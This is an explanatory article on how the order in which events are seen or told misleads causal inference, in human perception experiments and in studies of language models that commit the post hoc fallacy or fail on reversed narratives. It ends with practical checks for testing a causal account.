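A simple case shows how misleading the order could be. Suppose computer A passes the virus to B after two hours, and each computer shows its infection at a random moment in the ten hours after catching it. The chance that B shows its infection first is:

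½ × (1 − 2/10)² = 32%

The pattern of infections is more reliable than their order. If B can catch the virus only from A, and the connection sometimes fails, A will sometimes be infected without B, but B will never be infected without A.

People can also mistake the order of sentences for the order of events. In a 2006 study by Peter White, participants read statements about changes in the populations of five species and tried to work out which species ate which. The statements gave no information about timing. Bechlivanidis reports that participants did very badly in four experiments, and that their mistakes suggested they had read the statements as a timeline. Telling them not to do this didn't help. They improved only when White told them the actual order of the changes.

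Bramley and colleagues describe a similar mistake in experiments by Rottman and Keil. If a scientist stimulates one hormone in an amoeba and a second hormone appears that was absent from the previous reading, the scientist can reasonably suspect that the first caused the second. Participants drew this conclusion even when each reading came from a different amoeba, so they had no earlier reading of the same amoeba for comparison.

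### Why relying on order is often sensible

A single observation can show the order of events, while finding a correlation takes many. Order also rules out some causes completely, though it is only modest evidence for those that remain. People usually see everyday events as they happen, so they notice them in the order they occurred.

Temporal order is especially useful to people who are acting rather than only watching. In the experiments reported in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people who could intervene in a causal chain identified its structure more often than people who only observed it. Two of the experiments ruled out the explanation that intervening simply gave them better data. Lagnado and Sloman argue that timing is a more reliable sign of causal order when someone intervenes. A person who flips a switch knows that the flip came before the light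 and that the light did not cause the flip.

Someone reading about events has neither advantage. The order in a report may reflect when people noticed each event or how the writer chose to tell the story.

### When beliefs about causes change the reported order

Beliefs about causes can also affect the order people think they saw. Bechlivanidis and Lagnado first reported this in 2013 in *Does the “Why” Tell Us the “When”?*. Participants played seven rounds of a computer puzzle in which a green square had to hit a platform to turn a red rectangle into a star, and only a star could enter a purple box. They then watched a clip in which the rectangle entered the box first and became a star about 0.16 seconds later. The square hit the platform 0.2 seconds after that.

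Of the 31 people who had played the game, 39% reported exactly the order the game had taught them to expect, and 19% reported the true order. Of the 35 people who saw the clip without playing, 3% reported the order taught by the game, and 43% reported the true order. But the clip was hard to follow, since most people who had not played also got the order wrong. Two further puzzle experiments in Bechlivanidis's thesis did not confirm the effect.

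Bechlivanidis and Lagnado's *Time Reordered* used a slower and simpler clip of three squares in a row. Square A slid up to B and stopped. C, on the far side of B, immediately started moving, and B followed 0.35 seconds later. In a normal collision, B would have moved first and pushed C. Of the 29 people who saw this clip, 83% reported that B moved before C. When another 30 people saw B and C make the same movements without A, 83% correctly reported that C moved first.

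Reports from people who saw A are weak evidence of the true order. Suppose everyone reports B first when B moves first. People who saw A also reported B first 83% of the time when C moved first, so their report favours B having moved first by only 1/0.83, or about 1.2 to 1. For people who did not see A, the ratio is 1/0.17, or about 6 to 1.

People evidently noticed whether B moved but not when, which counts against the explanation that they missed its movement and guessed. In a second experiment, 58 people watched a clip and then tried to pick it out from a pair in which the other clip showed a normal collision. Only 38% of those who had seen the original clip chose correctly, compared with 72% of those who had seen a version in which B never moved. The 38% is 11 out of 29 people, which is not clearly different from guessing. It is therefore better evidence that they could not tell the two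 clips apart than that they reliably remembered the wrong one.

The effect seems to occur while people are watching, not only when they try to remember. *Human Vision Reconstructs Time to Satisfy Causal Constraints* reports three experiments in which 607 adults indicated when B and C occurred, and concludes that causality shaped the timing they experienced in real time. In *Causal Context Presented in Subsequent Event Modifies the Perceived Timing*, Umemura (2017) found a similar shift using a display in which a ball hit the floor and other objects then moved or changed colour.

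Bechlivanidis found that people who watched a clip repeatedly made fewer mistakes about the order, although most still reported the causal order. The effect almost disappeared when the instructions explicitly drew attention to the order.

These experiments involve gaps of less than half a second, so they don't show that people would reverse events hours apart. But when events are close together, a witness who believes that one caused the other may report the order that fits that belief. If an investigator then uses the reported order as evidence of causation, the reasoning is circular.

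### Language models trained on the order of events

A language model that correctly answers that smoking causes cancer may only be repeating its training data. To avoid this, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, invented 100 events with names like "event12" and a hidden graph of which caused which. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models (trained them further) on text that gave only the order of events, in sentences such as "event5 preceded event12".

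The test compared the probabilities the model gave to three statements about a pair of events: that the earlier event caused the later one, that the later caused the earlier, and that neither caused the other. The statement with the highest probability counted as the model's answer.

The first problem was word order. The table shows how often the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, identified the earlier event as the cause.

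| Training sentences | Test names cause first | Test names effect first |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier event named first ("preceded") | 93% | 2% |
| Later event named first ("followed") | 0% | 100% |

The model had learned which name comes first in a sentence and ignored what the sentence meant. Larger models did the same. Varying the order in as few as 10% of the training sentences made the models rely much less on word order.

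With the word order fully mixed, the smallest model correctly ruled out the later event as a cause of the earlier one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models of every size, up to 70 billion parameters, also concluded that the earlier event caused the later one more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three answers. Larger models did so more often. Joshi and colleagues call this inference the post hoc fallacy.

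Choosing "the earlier caused the later" more than 33.3% of the time is weak evidence of the fallacy by itself, because a model that used the order to rule out the reverse direction and then guessed between the other two answers would choose it half the time. This strategy doesn't easily explain why larger models chose it more often, because they were not significantly better at ruling out the reverse direction.

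Joshi and colleagues reduced the problem with further fine-tuning, adding sentences stating that some pairs of events were causally related and others were not. For pairs without such a sentence, the model then chose "neither caused the other" more often than "the earlier caused the later". The training had made the model more cautious, which is right when order is the only evidence, but no better at finding causes, because every pair in this test was causal in the hidden graph.

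The smallest model also did poorly when trained on better evidence, statements that one event would not have happened without another (Hume's second definition of a cause). It identified the cause only 29% of the time. Larger models did no better than guessing.

### Stories told out of order

Stories usually state what caused what, so a reader only has to keep track of it. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do this, using about 2,500 short stories, each based on a chain of causes. Some stories told the events in causal order and others in reverse. One reversed story began with a charity fundraiser, then described the wine tasting that had made it possible, and then the art exhibition that had led to the tasting. The stories were clear enough that researchers who had not seen the chains reconstructed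 98 out of 100 correctly.

GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, did very well when a story followed the causal order and much worse when the order was reversed, especially if the story was long. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference. The model also made mistakes when a story contradicted general knowledge, such as one in which lack of sleep made someone happier.

The most effective remedy was to have the model produce a complete causal graph of the story, and then read the answers from the graph without using the model again. This worked as well for reversed stories as for the others. The improvement disappeared when the researchers gave the model both its graph and the story. They suggest that building the graph makes the model process the whole story, while seeing the story again lets it return to the shortcut.

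### Tests of newer models

Llama 2 and GPT-4o are now old models. Later tests have found related weaknesses, but they didn't measure what Joshi and colleagues measured, so they don't show how often current models commit the post hoc fallacy.

- *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) found that some models did significantly worse when a text put the effect before the cause, especially if it only implied the causal link.
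- *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) reversed pairs of causes and effects, and models still judged about half of them to be causal. Some of these answers may be right, because climate change involves feedback. Warming melts ice, for example, and the loss of ice causes more warming.
- *TempoBench* (2025) compared two tasks on simulated systems. DeepSeek R1 was right on 96.0% of steps when it had to work out what happens next, but scored only 32.1% when it had to identify the smallest set of causes needed for an outcome.

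In October 2026, *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, tested how well five models could reconstruct the timing of events in 360 stories. The models received each story with a list of its events and had to say how every pair was related in time, but they were not asked about causes.

The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was right on 91% to 92% of pairs in which one event came entirely before the other, as long as the story, the list or both put the earlier event first. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the story put the later event first, as in a flashback, and the list did too. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite depended much more on the list's order, and was right less than 40% of the time whenever the list put the later event first. These figures cover only answers in a usable format, and the test did not include the strongest models available at the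 time.

### Checking an account of events

The experiments suggest several checks for a reader who receives an explanation of what happened, whether from a person or a model:

1. Write out the timeline from original records before reading the explanation. This prevents a belief about causes from influencing the order.
2. Compare the time of the supposed cause with the first sign of the effect. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which examines models' explanations of computer failures, gives the example of a model that blamed a backup starting at 12:20 for problems that had begun at 12:15.
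3. Look for evidence other than order behind words such as "caused" and "therefore". In the cellar, this could be a record showing that the pump was connected to the circuit that lost power.
4. Tell a model the same facts with the later event first and ask again. If its answer changes, it depended on the wording. If it stays the same, it may still be wrong. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash contradicted itself on only 0.3% of pairs in the October 2026 test, but about a quarter of its answers were incorrect.
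5. For a long story, ask the model for a full causal graph, and check each arrow against the text. Read the answer from the graph instead of asking the model to combine the two.
6. Ask whether the effect could have caused the supposed cause. If the account supports both directions, it should describe a feedback process and say which event came first on this occasion.
7. Ask whether the same explanation would have fitted the opposite outcome. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that looks for news behind price changes in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It linked a fall in the estimated chance that the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 to an article saying that Ethereum's price was flat. The system often gave the same article as the cause of changes in other Ethereum markets, whether their prices had risen or fallen.
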